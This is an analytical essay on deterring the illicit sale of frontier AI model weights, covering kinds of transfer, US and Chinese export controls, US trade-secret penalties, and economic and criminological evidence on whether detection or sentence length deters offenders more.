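# Deterring the illicit sale of frontier AI model weights: detection, penalties and whistleblower rewards

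## What counts as an illicit transfer of model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during its training, and a large language model has many billions of them. They are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has these files, the model's architecture (the design that determines how the weights act on an input) and enough suitable chips can run the model, modify it and copy it. The American companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability of their time, have traditionally kept their weights private. They run the models on their own servers and sell access, as Vagle (2026) describes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

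An employee with access to a model's weights could sell them secretly, and a company could sell its own weights in breach of export law. Security engineers try to make such sales impossible, while deterrence tries to make them unattractive through the threat of a penalty. How well the threat works depends on the chance that someone discovers the offence and traces it to the offender, the size of the penalty, and whether the offender has assets a court can seize. Economists and criminologists have studied these factors for decades, in crimes that have little to do with AI. Applying their findings to weights first requires a settled definition of the offence, because the acts worth deterring only partly overlap with those the law now punishes.

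### Why a copy is valuable and why nobody can recall it

A developer pays nearly all the costs of a frontier model, including chips, electricity, data, salaries and failed training runs, before the model has any users. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, less than an ordinary laptop can store, and one with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes. Someone who obtains the files through bribery or theft gets the finished model without paying to develop it.

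The buyer also escapes the owner's supervision. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes safeguards that rely heavily on measures a company can take only while it hosts the model. Anthropic monitors traffic to detect and stop attacks quickly, and it keeps customer data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempts to get around the safeguards. These measures don't cover a copy of the model that someone else runs. The copy would still be trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training.

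Running a frontier model at any scale takes a lot of hardware and skilled engineers, which suggests that the serious buyers of a stolen copy are rival developers and governments. A stolen model also loses most of its appeal once someone publishes an equally good one for free, so its price falls over time and a seller will probably do best soon after training ends.

Someone who steals model weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. An owner who does notice cannot get back to the earlier position, because a court can order a defendant to delete his files but cannot establish that no other copies exist. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same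 day that it was disabling Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every customer. A company can withdraw hosted access within hours like this, but nobody can do the same to a copy on a stranger's disk. A penalty for selling weights therefore has to deter the sale beforehand. Punishing a seller afterwards can discourage the next one, but it repairs very little of the damage from the first sale.

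### The forms of illicit transfer

A transfer of weights to another party is illicit if the owner did not consent to it or if it breaks the law. The second condition is needed to cover a company that illegally sells its own weights, because the company has consented to the sale.

The clearest case is an insider who takes the files and sells them. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access the owner granted. The buyer may be a competitor, a broker or a foreign intelligence service.

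An employee may also take weights to found a company or to bring to a new employer. He may half believe that he is only taking his own work with him. The reward comes over years as equity, salary or standing rather than as a payment for the weights, so the offence is harder to spot in bank records. But the new firm has to use the model to profit from it, which leaves traces.

A customer or partner can leak weights that it obtained lawfully. Owners sometimes give weights to outsiders, such as a cloud provider that serves the model or a client that insists on running it in its own data centre. Every such arrangement gives access to people whom the owner neither hired nor supervises.

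Finally, the owner may sell the weights to a buyer or destination without the licence the law requires. The sale harms the public rather than the company, so the company has no reason to report it. Management knows about the deal and may have planned it, and it also controls the internal monitoring that might catch an employee stealing the weights. The government therefore has to find out some other way.

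An outside hacker who breaks in and keeps the weights does not fit the definition well, because nobody with access gave them to him. If he then sells them, that sale is an illicit transfer.

### What falls outside

A workable test for a transfer of model weights is whether the customer ends up with a copy. A customer who pays for access to a hosted model sends prompts over the internet and gets answers, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes this point central to its legal analysis. US regulators long made the same distinction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, issued advisory opinions on remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls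 to Advanced AI Models* (2026), industry has relied on these opinions as support for the view that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Making software available for download abroad, by contrast, is an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Distillation, in which somebody sends a model a massive number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, comes closer to theft. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories, among them the Chinese developer DeepSeek, extract its models' capabilities this way. The resulting model may do much of what the original does, but its weights are different numbers, and the original files never leave the owner's servers. Distillation also requires a long stream of queries to the owner's systems, which the owner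 can study before closing the accounts responsible. A single sale of files produces no such stream, so evidence about detecting distillation is a poor guide to detecting a sale.

Open release is a transfer to everybody, with the owner's consent. It may well do more harm than a secret sale to one buyer, if the model is dangerous enough. But it is a lawful choice under most present rules, and after it there is no secret left to steal. (An employee who publishes the weights without permission has not made an open release. He has leaked them.)

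An engineer who changes jobs takes know-how with her, including which training methods worked and which wasted time. The law lets her use her general skill, but some of what she knows may be a trade secret of her old employer, which she may not use. In neither case has she taken the weights, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers. Her know-how may help a rival build a comparable model, but the rival would still need the chips and time to train it, which a buyer of weights would not.

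### Three hard cases

When a developer licenses its weights to its own subsidiary abroad, it has consented to the transfer, so the transfer is illicit only if the country the files leave has an export control that applies and the company ignores it. US export rules contain no general exemption for transfers within a corporate group. Under the US "deemed export" rule, even releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

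The definition should also include a change of ownership. When a foreign buyer acquires the developer, control over the weights passes to another party, even if the files stay on the same servers. Chinese regulators took that view in October 2026, when they listed the transfer of a technology's ownership or actual control to a foreign party among the exports that a company must register.

The best-known leak of a commercial model is another test of the definition. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of the French company Mistral's models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He did not name the customer or the employee. He said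 that the files carried a watermark and were a quantised version of an old model, meaning one that Mistral had compressed by storing each weight less precisely. Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed it quite openly. On the page that hosted the files, he only suggested that the poster might consider attribution, and other developers later built their own models from the leaked one.

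The Miqu leak was an illicit transfer because Mistral had consented to the customer having a copy of the weights, but not to the public having one. As far as Mensch's account goes, nobody sold anything, and a deterrent that works by making a sale unprofitable would have had no effect on someone acting out of enthusiasm. Mistral probably responded with good humour because the model was already old by its standards. A leak of a current flagship would be more serious, although the person leaking it might be no more motivated by money.

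### The offences and their maximum penalties

In the United States, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Weights behind a hosted service easily meet this definition, but published weights do not, and an owner who hands out copies freely may lose this protection.

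Section 1832 of the US criminal code covers stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, while intending or knowing that the theft will injure the owner. Section 1831 covers economic espionage, which is theft that the offender intends or knows will benefit a foreign government or its agent. Both sections also cover attempts, conspiracies, and buying or receiving a trade secret while knowing that it was stolen. A leaker like the one in the Miqu case might escape section 1832, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the leaker intended to benefit someone economically. Owners can also sue for damages under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016.

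Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation of export controls is a crime. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving wilfulness, and it can also bar the violator from exporting.

| US offence | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | 10 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 | The greater of $5 million or three times the value of the secret |
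| Economic espionage (section 1831) | 15 years in prison and a fine of $5 million | The greater of $10 million or three times the value of the secret |
| Wilful export violation | 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation | A fine of $1 million per violation |
| Civil export violation | The greater of $300,000, which BIS adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction | The same |

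A general federal provision lets a court exceed the fixed criminal fines and impose up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss. The rule of three times the value allows larger fines than it may seem to, because value includes the research costs that the receiving organisation avoided. For a model that would cost a rival $1 billion to reproduce, the maximum fine would be at least $3 billion. Courts and agencies usually impose sentences and penalties far below these maximums.

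The export offence carries the longest prison term, up to twenty years, which is more than the term for espionage. It is also the only one of these offences that can apply to an owner selling its own weights, since a company cannot steal its own secret. But it applies to such a sale only if export law covers weights, and US policy on that has moved back and forth since January 2025.

### US export controls on weights

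In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that added "a new control on artificial intelligence (AI) model weights" to existing controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry on the Commerce Department's control list for the unpublished weights of models whose training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) is 4E091. The rule also extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States.

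If this entry had been enforced, an owner who sold frontier weights to buyers in most countries without a licence would have committed a straightforward export offence. The rule became effective on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months but was not enforced.

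The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the classification for model weights. Gayed's investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) lists the other deletions: the provision on weights from foreign plants, the licence requirement for weights, and the regulations' definition of "model weights".

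No entry on the US control list now names model weights, but software and technology that no specific entry covers can still be "subject to" the export regulations. Exporters of such items need a licence for embargoed countries, for most organisations on the government's Entity List, and for certain end uses, including use by the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia (section 744.22). The argument that these rules cover weights is fairly strong. Harvard Law Review concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, but that giving access to a hosted model probably is not. Courts have had little occasion to decide the point. The rules could cover only unpublished weights, because the regulations exempt widely disseminated software.

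The November rule has its own end-use control, but it covers chips and related software and technology. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. This affects weights indirectly, because a buyer who lacks chips at home and cannot rent them abroad will pay less for a model that needs them.

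Whether a US company can legally sell its weights depends mostly on who the buyer is. Selling them to a Chinese military laboratory is very likely a crime, but selling them to a private firm in a friendly country probably requires no licence, regardless of what the firm later does with them.

### The letter to Anthropic

BIS can change this overnight for a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for a specified export. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

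On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world and to the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown traces the letter to a US company's complaint that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies that company as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It still complied, and shut both models down for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality.

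On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the letter's requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on releases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he kept the right to impose it again. Anthropic restored access on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026).

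Lawyers doubted that Commerce had the power to issue the order. To support a ban on all foreigners, Lutnick cited section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in listed countries, and a provision of the 2018 Act on interim controls for emerging technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown pointed out that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

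Most of these objections concern hosted access and would be much weaker against a letter about the weight files themselves. If an Anthropic employee had sold a copy of Mythos 5 to a foreign buyer on 20 June, prosecutors could have added an export charge to the charge of trade-secret theft. The weakest part of Commerce's argument, that sending answers to a user amounts to releasing the model, would not have come up. If Anthropic had kept serving ordinary customers in Toronto in defiance of the letter, it might have broken the law by selling them a service, but it would not have made an illicit transfer of weights, because no weights would have reached them.

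The government does not publish these letters, which weakens them as a deterrent. The company's managers and lawyers know what the letter forbids, but its engineers and the buyer may not. This letter became public within days because it shut down two widely used products, but one that only restricted the sale of weights might stay secret for years. BIS could instead publish a general control, and Mayer Brown suggests putting it in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list.

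### China's draft controls

China has been moving in the opposite direction from the United States. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

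The catalogue changes were a draft, open for public comment until 15 November, but a second part of the announcement took effect at once. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal with the ministry, giving the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The duty covers the sale of ownership abroad, licences for use abroad and a change of control to a foreign party, including deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Registration does not authorise the export, but it gives officials a record, and failing to register is a violation that is easy to prove.

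Whether a model falls under the duty depends on the technical descriptions in the announcement's annex. Most of the 40 entries have specific thresholds, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a question-and-answer text that China's Ministry of Commerce issued the same day. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology meets these thresholds. The ministry expects the great majority of AI technology to remain free to export. It would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies outright, including AI-driven generation of malicious code, and require licences for the other 26.

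The same text contains the clearest official line yet between weights and access. Once the catalogue is in force, installing a restricted model on local systems abroad will count as a technology export, but offering the same model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website will not. A company that deploys the model on its own cloud abroad, or releases AI technology as open source, will get a licence more or less automatically. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls. Lightweight versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt, even though this presumably transfers the weights. The ministry seems to be concerned about capable models passing into someone else's control, but not about small models on phones.

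Most of this law is too new to provide much evidence about deterrence. BIS never enforced its one published control on weights, so there are no violations or penalties under it to study. The letter to Anthropic was in force for eighteen days, and China's registration duty dates only from October. Trade-secret law is older, but most court cases under it concern source code, chip designs and chemical processes. Estimates of how a seller of weights would respond to a higher chance of discovery or a longer sentence therefore have to rely on evidence from the theft and smuggling of other things, and from less similar crimes.

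## The expected penalty and how a seller weighs it

Applying evidence from other crimes to the sale of model weights requires a model of how an offender decides. Most economists still start from the one Gary Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. In this model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different things.

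Three quantities describe the choice of an employee who could sell a model's weights. His gain, *b*, is what the buyer pays. The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that someone discovers the sale and traces it to him. His loss, *L*, is the monetary value of everything he suffers if caught: the fine, the career he loses, and the sum he would pay to avoid prison.

Suppose first that the seller keeps the payment whatever happens. With probability 1 − *p* he ends up with *b*, and with probability *p* he ends up with *b* − *L*. His average payoff is therefore *b* − *pL*, and he sells if this is greater than zero, the payoff from staying honest. The expected penalty is *pL*, which is $2 million for a 20% chance of detection and a loss of $10 million. Doubling either the chance or the loss raises it to $4 million, and deters him equally if he is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about the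 average outcome.

If offenders respond only to the expected sentence, long sentences are a cheap substitute for detection. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, compare a 30% chance of four years in prison with a 24% chance of five. An offender expects 1.2 years either way, so the number of offences and the cost of prisons stay the same, but the state spends less on catching people. Taken to its limit, the argument implies the longest possible sentences and very little detection. Becker thought English-speaking countries did something like this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they caught few offenders and punished them harshly. The argument fails for a seller of weights for several reasons. The best known is his attitude to risk, but it is probably not the most important.

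### Risk, time and the cost of a conviction

A risk-averse person prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average, and a risk-seeking person prefers the gamble. In *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, Mungan and Klick (2016) compare a 60% chance of losing $500 with a 50% chance of losing $600. The average loss is $300 in both cases, but the second threat deters a risk-averse person more because the possible loss is larger. Raising the penalty therefore deters a risk-averse person more than raising the detection probability by the same percentage, and the reverse is true for a risk-seeking person.

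Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that the certainty of punishment prevents crime better than its severity, and many judges and criminologists have agreed. Becker concluded that offenders who respond more to certainty than to severity must be risk-seeking. That would be an odd assumption about salaried engineers, and Mungan and Klick show that it is unnecessary, because other features of punishment produce the same behaviour.

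A long sentence lies mostly in the future, and people tend to discount the future, giving it less weight than the present. If a person counts each year in prison as a harm of *c* and discounts at a yearly rate *r*, the second year counts as *c*/(1 + *r*) today, the third as *c*/(1 + *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that at a rate of 10%, doubling a sentence from five years to ten makes it only 62% worse, whereas doubling the detection probability still doubles the expected penalty. Rare but long sentences may also stop being cheap for the state, because it has to lengthen them proportionally more than it cuts detection to deter as many people as before. Many criminologists believe that offenders discount more heavily than other people. An engineer who has waited four years for his shares is probably more patient than a burglar, so this effect may be weaker for sellers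 of weights.

A conviction also does harm that depends little on the length of the sentence. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a person to whom the first year in prison does 200 units of harm and each later year does 10. A 50% chance of ten years is then an expected harm of 145 units. Lengthening the sentence by a fifth, to twelve years, raises this to 155, while raising the probability by a fifth, to 60%, raises it to 174. AI engineers come close to this pattern, since a conviction for stealing weights would end their careers in the field whether they served one year or ten.

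The economist Gordon Tullock asked why it should matter to a criminal whether he faces a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison or a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* agrees with him on the ground that governments deal with whole populations and can ignore individual attitudes to risk. But the two threats are equal only if the years in prison are the offender's only loss from a conviction. If a conviction also ends a career worth $8 million, and each year in prison costs the offender $2 million, the first threat has an expected cost of $100,000 and the second only $28,000, so even a risk-neutral offender would much prefer the second.

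### When the seller also loses the payment

A court that convicts a seller can order him to give up what the buyer paid. If the court recovers the money, he keeps *b* if he isn't caught and loses *L* if he is. His expected payoff is now (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*, or *b* − *p*(*b* + *L*).

In *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, Mungan and Klick (2014) analyse the general case, in which the offender loses some fraction of the gain. Raising *p* makes him more likely both to be penalised and to lose that fraction, while raising *L* only increases the penalty. With full forfeiture, a 1% rise in *p* reduces the expected payoff by *p*(*b* + *L*)/100 and a 1% rise in *L* reduces it by only *pL*/100, so the rise in *p* deters a risk-neutral seller more. They prove that it also deters some risk-averse offenders more, as long as the court takes at least part of the gain.

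The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real employee. An employee receives an offer of $10 million. If caught, he forfeits the money, loses a career worth $8 million and goes to prison, which he counts as a loss of $2 million a year. With a one-year sentence, *L* is $10 million, and he breaks even at a detection probability of 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. With a ten-year sentence, *L* is $28 million, and the break-even probability falls to 26%.

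If the sentence is still one year and the detection probability is 20%, the sale has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.2 × 20, or $6 million. Doubling *p* cuts this to $2 million, but doubling *L* cuts it only to $4 million. The court doesn't control the $8 million career loss, so to double *L* it would have to raise the sentence from one year to six. On these figures, even a ten-year sentence leaves an expected payoff of $2.4 million, which is more than the payoff left by doubling the detection probability and keeping the one-year sentence.

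Discounting at 10% a year widens the gap. It lowers the cost of ten years in prison to this employee from $20 million to about $13.5 million in today's terms, and raises his break-even probability with a ten-year sentence from 26% to about 32%.

All this assumes that the court can recover the money. If the buyer paid into an account that no court can reach, the payoff goes back to *b* − *pL*. The employee then breaks even at a detection probability of 100% with a one-year sentence and 36% with a ten-year sentence. Tracing payments therefore helps both to prove the sale and to take back the proceeds.

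Prison delays an offender from spending hidden money. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, show that this delay alone can make a risk-averse offender respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. In Mungan and Klick's later example, a thief buries $100 and faces a 25% chance of 25 years in prison. At a discount rate of 10%, doubling that chance cuts the value of his loot by 29%, while doubling the sentence cuts it by 3%.

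### What a buyer might pay

The $10 million can't be checked against a market price because there is no open market in stolen weights. A commercial buyer should pay at most what it would cost to get an equally good model by other means, and published training costs give a rough idea of that amount. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Both models are old, and training a current frontier model from scratch very probably costs more than either figure.

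The actual price could be far lower. The seller can sell the same files again, so the buyer cannot count on exclusive access. The buyer may also be able to reproduce some of the model's capabilities by distillation, and cannot advertise a stolen model without raising questions about its origin. A government might pay more than any company, because it may want the model for military or intelligence work. Offers from a few million dollars to well over $100 million seem possible.

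That range is too wide to settle whether deterrence works, but the detection probability needed to deter a seller at each offer is easy to calculate. With forfeiture, the seller breaks even at *p* = *b*/(*b* + *L*). The table uses the same illustrative figures for career and prison.

| Offer | Break-even detection probability, one-year sentence | Break-even detection probability, ten-year sentence |
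|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 9% | 3% |
| $10 million | 50% | 26% |
| $50 million | 83% | 64% |
| $100 million | 91% | 78% |

Fairly weak detection is enough to deter sales at low prices. If the offer is $100 million, even a ten-year sentence deters the seller only if the authorities catch nearly four in five sellers, a difficult rate to achieve. With a 20% chance of detection and a ten-year sentence, a seller would need at least $7 million to make the sale worthwhile. That price would deter a small competitor from buying the weights but is unlikely to deter a state.

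### What the seller already has

Becker pointed out that prison costs more to people who could earn more outside it. Engineers at the leading AI companies are highly paid, usually partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. An employee who is fired generally loses the unvested part. If the employee in the example also had $10 million in unvested equity, his break-even probability with a one-year sentence would fall from 50% to 33%.

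A company can raise *L* in this way without a change in the law. It can also dismiss someone on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs, so the employee is more likely to lose his job and equity than to go to prison. But the effect fades as the shares vest, and it is weak for someone who already expects to be fired. It also doesn't reach contractors or a cloud provider's technicians, who may have access to the weights but aren't paid like the people who build them. For a contractor whose lost career is worth $1 million instead of $8 million, the break-even probability on a $10 million offer is 77% with a one-year sentence.

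### Fines and the judgment-proof seller

Economists have a simple rule that the expected fine for an offence should equal the harm it does, *h*, so that nobody gains from an offence that does more harm than it is worth to him. An offender pays the fine *F* only with probability *p*, so *pF* should equal *h*, which makes the fine *h*/*p*. If the probability of detection is 20%, only one offender in five pays, so the fine should be five times the harm. A sale of weights that did $1 billion of harm would then call for a fine of $5 billion.

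No engineer is likely to have $5 billion. Someone who cannot pay what the law demands is judgment-proof, and raising his fine further has no effect on him. If he owns $15 million, he expects to pay at most $3 million at a 20% detection probability. Even if the authorities caught him every time, he would pay only $15 million for $1 billion of harm, so better detection cannot make the expected fine equal the harm. A higher detection probability would still deter him more. Mungan and Klick give the example of a man with $10,000. Doubling a $10,000 fine should have no effect on him, but doubling his chance of paying it may have a large effect.

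Prison partly makes up for the limits of fines, because a person without assets can still lose years of his life. If each year in prison costs the seller $2 million, the twenty-year maximum for an export offence costs him $40 million, or about $19 million if he discounts at 10%. But longer sentences stop adding to the penalty once they exceed the years he has left, so a sentence of forty years instead of twenty may make no difference to someone who is 60.

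A penalty can deter a seller without being as large as the harm he causes. His expected loss only has to exceed his gain, and someone who sells a billion-dollar secret may receive a hundredth of its value. But a seller can pay only so much, so beyond a certain point the penalty can't increase with the harm.

### Marginal deterrence

Crino, Immordino and Piccolo (2017), in *Marginal Deterrence at Work*, describe marginal deterrence as the need to make penalties rise with the severity of the crime. If stealing a small, outdated model carries the maximum sentence, the penalty gives a thief who has decided to steal no reason to take that model instead of the flagship.

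The same goes for repeat sales. Suppose the employee in the example, who faces a one-year sentence and a 20% chance of detection, finds a second buyer who also offers $10 million. If *p* and *L* stay the same, the second sale raises his expected payoff from $6 million to $14 million. Offsetting that increase through the penalty alone would require another $40 million of loss, or twenty more years in prison. In practice, a second buyer also raises the chance of discovery, and that added risk may well deter the seller more than the law does.

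US law grades its penalties to some extent. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence than ordinary trade-secret theft, and export penalties apply to each violation. But the maximum for trade-secret theft is the same for an old model and a new one, and for an attempt and a completed sale, so any finer grading has to come from prosecutors and judges. Finer grading matters most for an employee who has copied the files but not yet sold them. A much lighter penalty for coming forward then gives him a reason to stop, which prevents most of the harm. However, it also makes employees less afraid to copy the files in the first place.

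### The objection that offenders do not calculate

Becker's approach requires only that some people respond when the probability of detection or the penalty changes. Few people calculate the expected penalty before breaking the law. Some act on impulse or out of anger, and others assume that nobody will catch them. Becker anticipated this objection and wrote that his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor rapid calculation. Among a thousand employees with access to weights, nearly all might refuse any offer, and one or two might accept whatever the risk. Deterrence works on those in between, who can respond to a colleague's arrest without calculating the expected penalty.

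Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, argue that most criticism of the model concerns how it describes the choice, and that economists can change the description and still treat crime as a choice. That is fair, but the flexibility makes the model less useful for prediction. Becker counts psychological rewards as part of the gain, so the model can accommodate the over-enthusiastic leaker of Mistral's weights, but no one could have used it beforehand to work out what penalty would have stopped him.

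Selling weights probably involves more calculation than most crimes, since the seller has to find a buyer and agree on a price, which gives him time to think about prison. He weighs the probability of detection as he perceives it, which may be far from the true one. Deterring only some sellers is also less reassuring than deterring only some burglars. If a tenth of burglars give up, people lose roughly a tenth less property, but if three employees are willing to sell the same model and a longer sentence deters two of them, the third can still sell all of it.

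## Does detection probability matter more than penalty size?

Becker's model leaves open whether someone who could sell model weights would respond more to a higher chance of discovery or to a heavier penalty. The answer depends on their attitude to risk, their patience and what they would lose besides their freedom. Criminologists and economists have tried to measure the two effects, mostly in street crime, where a higher chance of getting caught deters fairly reliably but a longer sentence often has no detectable effect. Far fewer studies cover employees and taxpayers, who are more like the people with access to weights, and some studies of employees suggest that heavier penalties deter more.

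Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed economic research, mainly from the previous twenty years. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment. In *Deterrence*, an earlier review for economists, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) similarly found that police presence consistently deters crime, but that lengthening already long sentences has a modest effect at most.

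In a later chapter, also titled *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim. An offender goes to prison only if the police catch him, a prosecutor charges him, a court convicts him and a judge chooses prison. The chance of prison is the product of these four probabilities, and almost all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first, the chance of being caught. That evidence therefore supports efforts to find out who sold a model. It is an open question whether a higher conviction rate among people already caught would deter anyone.

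### Longer sentences

Comparing crime rates in places with long and short sentences is weak evidence about deterrence, because legislators often respond to crime waves with harsher laws. Long sentences also prevent some crimes by keeping offenders in prison, even if the threat deters nobody. The more convincing studies compare similar people who face different sentences for largely accidental reasons.

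In Florida, offenders pass from the juvenile courts to the much harsher adult courts when they turn 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary followed about 64,000 young people first arrested before the age of 17, and found only a tiny sudden fall in offending at 18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey that asked young men how likely they were to go to jail if they stole a car. Their estimates rose by 5.2 percentage points on average when they reached the age for adult courts, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Nagin counts both studies among the five on imprisonment that he finds convincing.

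California's three-strikes law of 1994 made a much bigger change. Someone with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for any further felony, even a minor one. In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) compared people who had two strikes with people who had also stood trial twice for strike offences, but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of those trials. Since trial outcomes depend partly on luck, such as the quality of a witness or a lawyer, the two groups should have been alike in other ways. Police arrested the people with two strikes 15 to 20% less often, depending on the calculation.

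*The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review by the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, calculates how strongly arrests respond to sentence length. If the third strike raised a typical sentence about fourfold, from 64 months to 22 years, then a 15% fall in arrests implies an elasticity of −0.12. At that rate, doubling a sentence would reduce offending by about 8%.

Even this may be too high. Open Philanthropy obtained the original data and found that the people with two strikes had fewer earlier arrests (7.6 on average, against 8.5) and had been slightly older at their first arrest, so they may already have been less inclined to crime. Nearly all the difference in later arrests also came from drug offences, for which they had 31% fewer arrests. For the major crimes in the FBI's standard statistics, the difference was 0.3%. The same people had fewer drug arrests even before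 they faced long sentences under the law, so the drug result is doubtful evidence that such sentences deter people who offend for profit.

The evidence is similar for laws that add years to a sentence if the offender used a gun. David Abrams found in 2012 that gun robberies fell by about 16% within three years of such a law, again an elasticity of about −0.1. He found no clear effect on gun assaults, and Open Philanthropy found that modest changes to his analysis altered the robbery result. Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig studied a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that moved gun offenders with felony records into federal courts, where sentences were far longer, and found no apparent deterrence.

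The best evidence that severity deters comes from Italy. In July 2006 the Italian parliament cut most prisoners' sentences by three years to relieve severe overcrowding, and about 22,000 people were released on 1 August. Anyone who reoffended within five years had to serve the suspended part of the old sentence, between one and 36 months, on top of the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face quite different amounts of extra prison time for reoffending, depending only on when they had entered prison.

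*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) uses seven months of data on 25,814 people released under this law. Each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, from a base of about 11.5%. The estimated elasticity of −0.74 is six times the one from California, and implies that a 50% longer expected sentence would cut reoffending by about 35%. People whose original sentences were relatively long did not seem to respond to the extra months.

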